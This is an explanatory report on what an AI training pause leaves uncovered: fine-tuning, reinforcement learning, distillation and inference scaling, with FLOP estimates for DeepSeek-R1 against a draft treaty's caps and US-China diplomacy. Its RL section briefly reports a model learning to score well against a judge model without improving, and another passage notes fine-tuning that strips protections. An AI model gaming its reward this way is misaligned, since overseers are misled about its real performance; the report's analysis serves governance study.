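# Algorithmic research, fine-tuning and inference scaling during an AI training pause

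## What a training pause stops and what it leaves running

A training pause is a commitment not to start or continue AI training runs above a stated size or of a stated kind. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many such pauses since 2023, mostly because they worry that companies will build systems people cannot control. Most proposals target only the very large training run that begins a model's development. A developer that gave up these runs could still make its models more capable in several other ways. This matters most when two rivals pause together, because each must then judge how the other is using the methods still allowed.

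### From raw data to a finished product

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns one piece of text into another through a long calculation. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this calculation, and a leading model can have hundreds of billions of them or more. Before training, the weights are random and the output is meaningless.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. Engineers collect enormous amounts of text and computer code, cut it into short fragments, and have the program guess each fragment from the ones before it. After every batch of guesses, the training software slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the guesses better. Over trillions of fragments, the weights come to reflect grammar, facts, programming conventions and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help to predict what comes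 next. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The leading models since 2023 have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A freshly pretrained model can continue almost any text but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training, which covers any later training that changes the weights, turns it into something a customer would pay for. One form is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as several thousand good answers or a collection of legal contracts. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring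 attempts more likely. RL suits tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests.

The finished model may be too slow and expensive for everyday use, so the company trains a smaller one on its outputs. This process, called distillation, gives the smaller model much of the larger one's skill at a fraction of the cost. A competitor can try the same thing by sending questions to the public service and training on the answers.

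Once the product is on sale, every reply involves inference, which means running the trained model without changing its weights. The company can still improve the answers by letting the model write out pages of working first, or by having it produce a hundred answers and keeping the best. Researchers call this inference scaling, and it uses more computation per task. Meanwhile, other staff test new methods by training models perhaps a thousand times smaller than the product, and the methods that work go into the next large run. This work produces algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lowers the computation needed to reach a given capability.

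A pause on large training runs stops a company from pretraining its next model. The company can still fine-tune and distill its existing models, run them for longer on each task, and conduct small-scale experiments. These are gray-zone activities, meaning work that raises capability without a new large pretraining run and that a simple pause does not clearly forbid or permit.

### Why the early proposals aimed at pretraining

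The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, targeted large-scale AI training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most also target scale, by regulating any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation.

The main argument for doing so is that training computation tracks capability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, by which a model's performance improves predictably as its developer spends more computation on training it. A threshold in FLOP therefore works as what two specialists, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, call an "initial filter": it picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and leaves the rest of the industry alone. By an estimate that MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft treaty cites,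 a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have caught only about thirty models by 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe.)

Large runs are also hard to hide, and the computation they use is easy to measure. They need thousands of specialised chips, which come through a few firms. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 paper in which Girish Sastry and others call computation "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". For example, if a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 performs 10¹⁹ and completes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the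 planned duration can calculate this total before the run begins. Nobody can calculate a model's capability in advance this way, and even after training it can be measured only imperfectly.

People who agree on the measure still disagree widely about where to set the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports from developers above 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds. Those in the review by Scholefield and colleagues include 10²⁵ FLOP from the campaign group PauseAI, 10²⁴ from a paper by Robert Trager and others, 10²³ from a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, and 10²¹ from a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The imaginary cluster above would pass the EU's threshold in under twelve days and Miotti and Wasil's in a hundred seconds. A limit at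 the top of this range would affect a handful of companies, while one at the bottom would also affect university laboratories and cover a good deal of post-training and experimental work.

### The factors a cap leaves free

A model's capability depends on the size of its pretraining run, the efficiency of its training methods, the gains from post-training, and how much computation the developer spends when the model runs. A crude approximation is to multiply these factors. Effective compute, a standard notion in the field, is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. The table extends this product to post-training and inference. All the numbers in it are invented.

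| Factor | Growth in a year, no pause | Growth in a year, pretraining frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining computation | ×4 | ×1 |
| Efficiency of training methods | ×3 | ×3 |
| Gain from post-training | ×2 | ×2 |
| Gain from computation at run time | ×2 | ×2 |
| Product | ×48 | ×12 |

On these figures, the pause cuts the year's product to a quarter, from 48 to 12. Capability has tended to rise by roughly equal steps with each doubling of computation, so doublings are the better unit. A factor of 48 is about 5.6 doublings and a factor of 12 is about 3.6, so measured this way the pause removes a little over a third of the year's growth.

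Multiplying the factors is a simplification, because they are not independent. Methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones, so a developer that isn't allowed to test them at full scale will probably improve its methods more slowly. Post-training an ageing base model probably yields smaller and smaller gains. But a pause also frees the chips and engineers that the large run would have used, and the developer can move them to the activities that remain. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

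Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recently put itself in a similar position. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 over safety and security concerns. According to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in the notes to his announcement that smaller-scale internal research continues and will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. This forecast comes from an interested party and concerns a delay of about six weeks, during which the company is also moving engineers from capabilities work to safety.

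A fixed cap also loosens over time. If methods improve threefold a year, the invented rate in the table, then after two years a run at a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP can achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the parties set the cap. To account for this, Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and Heim and Koessler think revisions may be needed every couple of months. A cap also constrains the leader before the follower, since a state whose largest run so far is 10²⁴ FLOP can still scale up its runs tenfold under a limit of 10²⁵.

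Specialists disagree, as Scholefield and colleagues note, over whether a threshold should cover only pretraining or also post-training and inference. Including those would leave less uncounted, but it would still miss training methods, which Heim and Koessler describe as "hard to quantify". They say there is no objective or standard way to measure the quality of training data either. The activities that a pause on pretraining leaves running therefore largely lack the qualities that made pretraining a good target. The correlation between compute and capability is also weaker support for a threshold than it looks. Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, stresses that scaling laws are observations about past models and don't guarantee how the next one will perform. The developers of those past models were free to improve everything at once. If a treaty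 freezes pretraining while the other factors keep growing, the size of the pretraining run will be a poorer guide to what a model can do.

MIRI acknowledges that large training runs "are not the only source of rapid gains in AI capability". Its draft of an example treaty between the United States and China therefore sets a separate limit on post-training and restricts some research on algorithms and chips.

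### Pausing on condition that the other side does

Anthropic's delay is unilateral, unlike a reciprocal pause, which each side keeps only as long as the other does. The company set the terms itself, and no one else has promised anything in return. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, whatever its competitors do.

A negotiated treaty is more formal than a reciprocal pause has to be. The MIRI draft defines its terms in a separate article, sets up a technical body to monitor chips and training runs, gives each party five days to answer an inquiry, and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. A reciprocal pause could take that form, or it could rest on a joint statement or parallel announcements, with no inspectors or arbiter. In that case, each side would decide for itself whether the other had complied, and its remedy for a violation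 would be to resume training.

The trade truce between the United States and China has a similar problem. China has suspended its curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension days before the deadline. Earlier that month, Washington had brought in new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry said these violated understandings between the two presidents, but it kept the truce while it waited to see how strictly the Americans would enforce the rules, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, spoke of "having some patience" and of keeping "many options". The two governments disagree about what the truce covers, but it survives because China has so far judged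 that ending it would do more harm than putting up with the new rules. An AI training pause that left the status of many activities unclear would invite the same kind of dispute, over conduct that is harder to see than a published export rule.

### Where matters stand

As of early December 2026, no known agreement between the United States and China limits AI training. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two governments agreed, by the American account, to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence") and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that these steps would not restrain either country's AI development and have no verification or enforcement. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott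 Bessent, announced a shared understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This understanding concerns how armies use AI, and no written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account has no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. In the latest American step, a domestic one, the White House and six technology companies set dates on 3 December for internal safety controls and outside auditors, but none of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns the size of training runs.

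MIRI sketches a path to a treaty in which the two countries first open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other in advance about major training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The September channel is a start on secure communication, but nothing that either government has announced includes advance notice of training runs. According to the commentary in War on the Rocks, the great powers have little appetite for new arms control, and both countries will probably resist constraints on a technology whose military value is still so uncertain. So if a pause comes soon, it may well be informal and reciprocal, with little text to settle what it covers.

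The next Trump–Xi meeting is due within days, at the G20 summit in Florida. Any reciprocal pause that came out of such talks would depend on whether the two sides can define fine-tuning, distillation, inference scaling and small experiments precisely enough, and observe them well enough, to include them. If these activities are left out, the pause would also depend on whether a rival's pursuit of them counts as defection, meaning conduct that justifies the other side in treating the pause as broken.

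## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning of existing models

A company that stops pretraining still has the weights of its last model, and post-training is the most direct way to improve them. Most leading developers publish little about how they do this. The main exception, according to *How far can reasoning models scale?* by the research institute Epoch AI, is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* by DeepSeek researchers Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes the work. A longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the settings, the number of chips and the hours.

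DeepSeek-R1 is old by the standards of late 2026, but it is still one of the best public examples of what a developer can gain after pretraining stops. DeepSeek made it entirely by post-training DeepSeek-V3, which it had already finished pretraining.

### Fine-tuning on examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on questions paired with good answers. It adjusts the weights to make each successive token (fragment of text) in the answer more probable. DeepSeek went through its examples two or three times, making smaller adjustments as training progressed.

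Fine-tuning a model on a small dataset takes very little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model with three passes over 10,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred thousand times less. That is below even the lowest threshold that anyone has proposed for a treaty, 10²¹ FLOP.

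Fine-tuning a model on written answers is limited mainly by the supply of good examples. Guo and colleagues argue that these answers can also hold a model back, because people tend to leave out the checking and backtracking that led to the answer, and a model that imitates written answers can do little better than its examples.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The DeepSeek team therefore skipped fine-tuning in its first experiment and applied RL directly to the pretrained weights of V3. The result was a model called R1-Zero. Its training repeated one loop:

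1. The software drew 32 questions and had the model write 16 separate attempts at each, 512 in all. The model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to twice that.
2. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 or 0, and for code it ran a set of tests. It also rewarded answers in the required layout.
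3. The software compared each attempt with the other fifteen at the same question and adjusted the weights to make the better ones likelier.
4. It started again with new questions, 10,400 times, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

In the third step, each attempt gets an advantage A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation), where r is its score and the mean and standard deviation come from its group of sixteen. Leaving aside the layout reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

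The software then adjusts the weights to raise the average of ρ × A, where ρ is the probability of an attempt under the adjusted weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. To keep the process stable, the software gives no further credit once ρ passes a set limit, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

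DeepSeek collected about 80,000 checkable questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, and left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. For open-ended requests such as writing, the team trained a second model to score the answers. The model in training learned to produce answers that scored well without being better, a familiar problem in RL, and its scores kept rising while its results on programming contests fell. DeepSeek limited RL with this second model to a few hundred steps.

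Much of the computation in RL goes to generating attempts. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active weight per token, and training on it takes about six, so generation is about a quarter of the arithmetic. It usually takes a larger share of the time, because the model produces one token after another and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If a developer generates many attempts and fine-tunes only on the correct ones, nearly all the computation goes to generation. To an outside observer, generation looks much like serving customers.

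### What RL added to a fixed base model

Starting from V3's pretrained weights, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training loop. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. On the hardest fifth of a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's attempts also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

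However, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within an answer and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further steps that alternated between fine-tuning and RL.

| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating (contest programming) | SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, %) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL only | 77.9 | 1,444 | 43.2 | 24.7 |
| After first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 1,534 | 39.6 | 50.1 |
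| After first RL stage | 74.0 | 1,687 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 1,746 | 45.6 | 62.1 |
| Final R1, after second RL stage | 79.8 | 2,029 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

The first fine-tuning used only thousands of worked solutions, which R1-Zero had written and people and another model had cleaned up. This step took little compute and brought the same pretrained weights to 59% on the AIME, so most of what RL had found could be passed on through written examples. Gains in software repair were small. DeepSeek attributes this to slow tests, which delayed RL so much that the team used little of it on such tasks.

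Two things qualify the jump on the AIME. First, V3's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and the DeepSeek team believes that RL mostly drew out abilities the pretrained model already had. If so, developers with a strong pretrained model that has had little RL have the most room to improve during a pause. Second, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, examined the charts for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He concluded that RL gave a modest gain at a fixed answer length, and a larger one by teaching the model to use about thirty times as much written working. On his account, part of the gain from RL requires extra compute each time the model runs.

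RL did this with little training computation. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, to a new method rather than a much larger training budget. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1's post-training at $294,000, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. V3 had cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so post-training added about 5%. The $294,000 excludes DeepSeek's trial runs on a smaller model, which used other chips.

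### How far the returns go

Developers have since used far more computation for RL, though they rarely publish the amounts. As an illustration, Ord says that if RL added 1% to the computation used to pretrain o1, it added 10% for o1's successor, o3, which used ten times as much RL. In July 2025 a chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that its Grok 4 had used as much computation for RL as for pretraining. That October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

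Ord also estimated how much the extra RL improved performance. OpenAI's charts show o1's AIME score rising from about 33% to 66% as RL computation grew 100-fold. In a later chart, the score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL computation grows 10,000-fold. Giving a model 100 times more computation per question often raises its score from about 20% to 80%. In the middle of the range, a tenfold increase in RL therefore adds around 15 points, while a tenfold increase in inference adds around 30. Ord concludes that RL has to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold growth in inference.

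To compare RL with pretraining, Ord starts from the hundredfold growth in pretraining compute between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. Earlier estimates equate this with about a thousandfold growth in inference compute, or three tenfold steps. RL needs twice as many steps, so he calculates that matching one such jump would take six, or a millionfold growth in RL compute.

Scaling up RL added little to total training compute while RL was small. Going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total by about 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. A plausible reason RL teaches a model so little for the compute it uses is that the model gets feedback only once, at the end of each attempt, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency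 of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that tasks at the edge of current ability take over a million tokens, so the model learns less than one bit per million tokens it generates.

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), agreed that extra inference is often cheaper than RL for tasks that a model can already solve. But it argued that the data on RL scaling are thin, that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and that RL can teach a model tasks that no amount of inference would let it solve. The first two points seem right. Ord's curves come mostly from one company and one mathematics competition, so his 10,000 is a rough figure for the methods of 2024 and 2025. The third point matters most for a pause, because a developer with idle chips and no pretraining to do could apply RL to kinds of work that it had neglected, where returns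 would not yet have diminished.

A more controlled study supports the idea of a separate curve for each recipe. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted the success rate of RL-trained models to an S-shaped curve:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the computation spent, C_mid is the amount that gets halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a hypothetical model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 80% and B equal to 1, reaches 50% at C_mid, about 75% at ten times C_mid, and only 79% at a hundred times C_mid. To improve much further, the developer has to raise the ceiling by improving the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues compared recipes in runs of 3,500 to 8,000 chip-hours and combined the best ones. A cap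 on the size of RL runs would not stop that kind of work.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft (full text in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*) covers post-training in more detail than any other proposal. Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, meaning its weights and similar values. This explicitly includes pretraining, fine-tuning, RL, large searches over training settings that update the weights, and self-play, in which a model learns from contests with itself. Any training on a model from before the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer can't resume pretraining an old model under another name.

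Article IV sets the limits:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Pretraining a new model | Post-training, including all training of older models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

To get approval, the state must report the run to the treaty's technical body before it starts, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and both agree in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, to keep out new algorithms. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

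The limit on post-training is ten times lower than the limit on pretraining because older models are already so capable before post-training begins. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had released the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but think a treaty can prevent large modifications to them. The largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored has the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about 73 days to reach 10²³.

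MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the effect of post-training computation on performance is much less well understood than that of pretraining computation. The 10²³ figure is therefore a judgment, and R1 can be used to test it.

### Whether R1 would have broken the cap

DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. RL took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 for R1, or 278 hours in all. That is about 142,000 chip-hours, or 5.1 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. At the draft's figure of 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, the chips could have performed at most 5.1 × 10²³ operations. No cluster gets near its maximum, so assuming these chips ran at 20 to 50% of it, the total was between 1.0 × 10²³ and 2.5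 × 10²³ FLOP.

| RL run | Chip-hours | At 20% of maximum speed (FLOP) | At 50% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 0.7 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| R1 | 41,000 | 0.3 × 10²³ | 0.7 × 10²³ |
| Both | 142,000 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

The runs combined reach or pass the cap. On its own, R1-Zero exceeds the cap only if the chips ran at more than about 28% of their maximum speed, and R1, the model DeepSeek built for users, stays below it.

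Counting tokens gives a lower estimate. Even if all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts had run to the maximum length, the model would have written about 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens. At eight operations per active weight per token, that comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the cap. This rule of thumb omits some extra computation for very long texts, but most attempts must have been well short of the maximum. Before DeepSeek published its settings, Ege Erdil estimated that R1's RL took 6 × 10²³ FLOP and two trillion tokens, an estimate Epoch AI cites. The published settings would have allowed R1-Zero about a tenth as many tokens.

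The two methods can differ by a factor of six or more, so the treaty would have to specify which one to use. The draft counts operations performed, which favours the developer, but an inspector who knows only the number of chips and the hours they ran can calculate only the maximum. Chips of this class can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers that the draft uses as its standard. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer that switched to them would use up its allowance faster. The draft also doesn't specify whether writing attempts counts as part of the training run. If it doesn't, the total falls by a quarter. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting needs more precise rules.

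The same cap would also affect developers very differently, depending on how much RL their models have already had. About 10²³ FLOP of RL took V3's pretrained weights from 16% to 78% on the AIME. For a model that has already had 10²⁵ FLOP of RL, another 10²³ is an increase of 1%, which on Ord's curve adds less than a tenth of a point, assuming the same recipe and the same kind of task. The cap would probably hold leading developers close to where they are, while a follower with a strong pretrained model that has had little RL could still make a jump like R1's.

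### Runs that stay below the limit

The draft sets its limits per run, and neither Article II nor Article IV gives a rule for adding runs together. RL is easy to divide into separate runs because it consists of thousands of small updates, and a developer can save the weights after any of them and resume training later. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each comply with the cap but together use 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the limit.

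Inspectors could prevent this, since each of those runs needs their written approval and either side can refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, however, and a hundred runs just under that size add up to nearly 10²⁴ FLOP. They would take about two years at full speed on 16 unmonitored H100s. A large cluster would be faster, but the draft puts large clusters under monitoring. It is unclear whether the monitors would object to a hundred lawful runs in a row.

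The EU's AI Act instead counts the computation behind a model cumulatively, and its recitals include pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the sum. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 treat whatever a company does to its own model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, so the computation from the ten runs above would be added together. A different company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's legal duties for the result once its modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company can't find out the original figure, a third of the relevant legal threshold applies instead.

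The one-third rule would be far too loose for a pause. A third of V3's computation is about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the MIRI cap, and for a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP the allowance would exceed 3 × 10²⁵. But the European rule only determines who has to do the paperwork. The cumulative count would be more useful for a treaty. Two rivals could agree on a limit for the total computation used in post-training since the start of the pause, applied to every model descended from the same weights.

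R1's history shows how a developer could get around even that. Both fine-tuning steps started again from V3's pretrained weights, so R1-Zero's RL affected the final R1's weights only through the text that R1-Zero wrote. Adding up the compute of the runs that updated R1's weights would therefore leave out R1-Zero's RL run, which was the larger of the two. A rule that also counted the compute for generating data would include the 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek used for this, but not the 101,000 used to train the model that wrote the data. To include those, the total would have to count the training of any model that supplied data.

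### Post-training as a means of repair

Developers also use post-training to make models safer, so a cap could stop them from fixing a model that people still use. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord lists teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, to be honest and to follow instructions among the ordinary purposes of post-training. A pause on RL might therefore leave known faults in place for years.

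DeepSeek trained a safety judge on 106,000 prompts with responses that annotators had marked safe or unsafe. During R1's final RL stage, the judge scored the model's entire output, including its reasoning, on questions about harmful subjects. The team rated R1's safety without external risk controls as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and relied on a separate risk control system to improve it. It also warned that R1's reasoning could make dangerous instructions more practical if someone got past the safeguards.

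Repairs on this scale would fit under the MIRI cap. DeepSeek used the judges only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. If all steps used about the same amount of compute, those 400 took at most a quarter of R1's 41,000 chip-hours, or between 0.7 and 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is around the level at which monitoring begins and less than a fifth of the cap. The objection is stronger for the largest models, because the compute per token rises with the number of active weights. The same repair on a model with ten times as many active weights could take up to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would exceed the cap.

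Paragraph 4 of the draft's Article IV lets the technical body authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's Director-General considers safe. An exception can permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval. Safety training isn't named, so it would qualify only if the Director-General considered it safe. The United States and China can each veto an exception, so either could block the other from fixing its models.

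The Director-General would also have to decide what counts as a repair. In R1's final stage, DeepSeek mixed safety questions with mathematics, code and general requests and added the rewards together. The same run that taught the model to avoid harmful answers raised its Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. The draft gives inspectors access to the training data, so they could insist on a run that contained only safety questions. An informal reciprocal pause would have no inspectors and nobody to grant an exception, so a developer fixing a fault would have to explain its run to a rival that couldn't check the data.

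The cap does not stop people from fine-tuning a model in ways that weaken its protections. Guo and colleagues warn that anyone can do this to a publicly released model, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes around 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below every limit in the draft.

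## Distillation from another model's outputs

A shortage of good examples limits fine-tuning. Distillation eases it because a strong model (the teacher) can write millions of examples for another model (the student). The student can learn to copy either the teacher's probabilities or its text, and each method needs a different kind of access to the teacher.

### Copying probabilities and copying text

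Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), trained students to match a teacher's whole list of probabilities. For a language model, the training software adjusts the student's weights at each position in the text to reduce a loss:

L = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.088. It is zero when the two lists match. Hinton and colleagues also flattened both lists before comparing them, by dividing the models' raw scores by a number called the temperature. This raises the small probabilities, so the student learns which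 wrong answers the teacher ranks close to the right one.

To calculate this loss, a developer needs the teacher's weights or its owner's cooperation, because commercial services reveal at most a few of the probabilities. Training on the teacher's text is easier. This is supervised fine-tuning with the teacher's answers as examples. At each position, the loss is −ln q for the token the teacher wrote. Since the teacher picks token i with probability pᵢ, the average loss is −Σ pᵢ × ln qᵢ, which is L plus an amount that doesn't depend on the student. Given enough text, both methods therefore push the student towards the same probabilities, though each token of text carries less information than a full list of probabilities.

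Developers need only ordinary access to a teacher model to train a student model on the text of its replies. The most useful replies include the teacher's reasoning, which some companies hide or summarise. The teacher can also score the student's attempts, replacing the judge in reinforcement learning (RL).

### What the student learns

DeepSeek distilled R1 this way in January 2025. R1 wrote most of a set of about 800,000 examples, and the team fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The DeepSeek-R1 preprint gives the results for five of them as follows:

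| Model | Weights (billions) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 954 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 1,189 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 1,481 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 1,691 |
| Llama student | 70 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 1,633 |
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 |

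Every student scored below R1. The 32-billion-weight student came within about seven points of R1 on the AIME but was well behind it in contest programming. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model with RL alone, and after more than 10,000 steps it scored 47.0% on the AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version.

Distillation also took little computation. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the 32-billion-weight student went through them three times, its training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 1/100 to 1/40 of what DeepSeek used for RL on R1-Zero and R1, and well below the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval.

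Distillation can work with much less data and compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME questions before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the software made it reason for longer. Thirty questions is a small test, but a gain this large is unlikely to be luck.

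A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the student must have had most of the knowledge already. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this with 17,000 examples in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). Training on solutions that ended in wrong answers lowered the student's accuracy by only 3.2 points, while shuffling or deleting the reasoning steps lowered it far more. These students mostly learned to set out steps, check them and backtrack. A student with weak pretraining would probably gain less.

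A developer that holds the teacher's weights can do better than training a student to copy the teacher's text. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a student with 8 billion weights that reached 55.0% on the AIME by copying text. Adding RL raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. In a third version, the student wrote its own attempts, and the training software compared its probabilities with the teacher's at every token. This version reached 74.4% with about 1,800 chip-hours, probably a tenth of what RL took because the student got feedback at every token.

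### The dispute over American models

Copying text from American models has caused friction between Washington and Beijing throughout 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China that accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Reuters quotes OpenAI as writing that DeepSeek employees had worked around OpenAI's access restrictions and written code to collect outputs for distillation. The News reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

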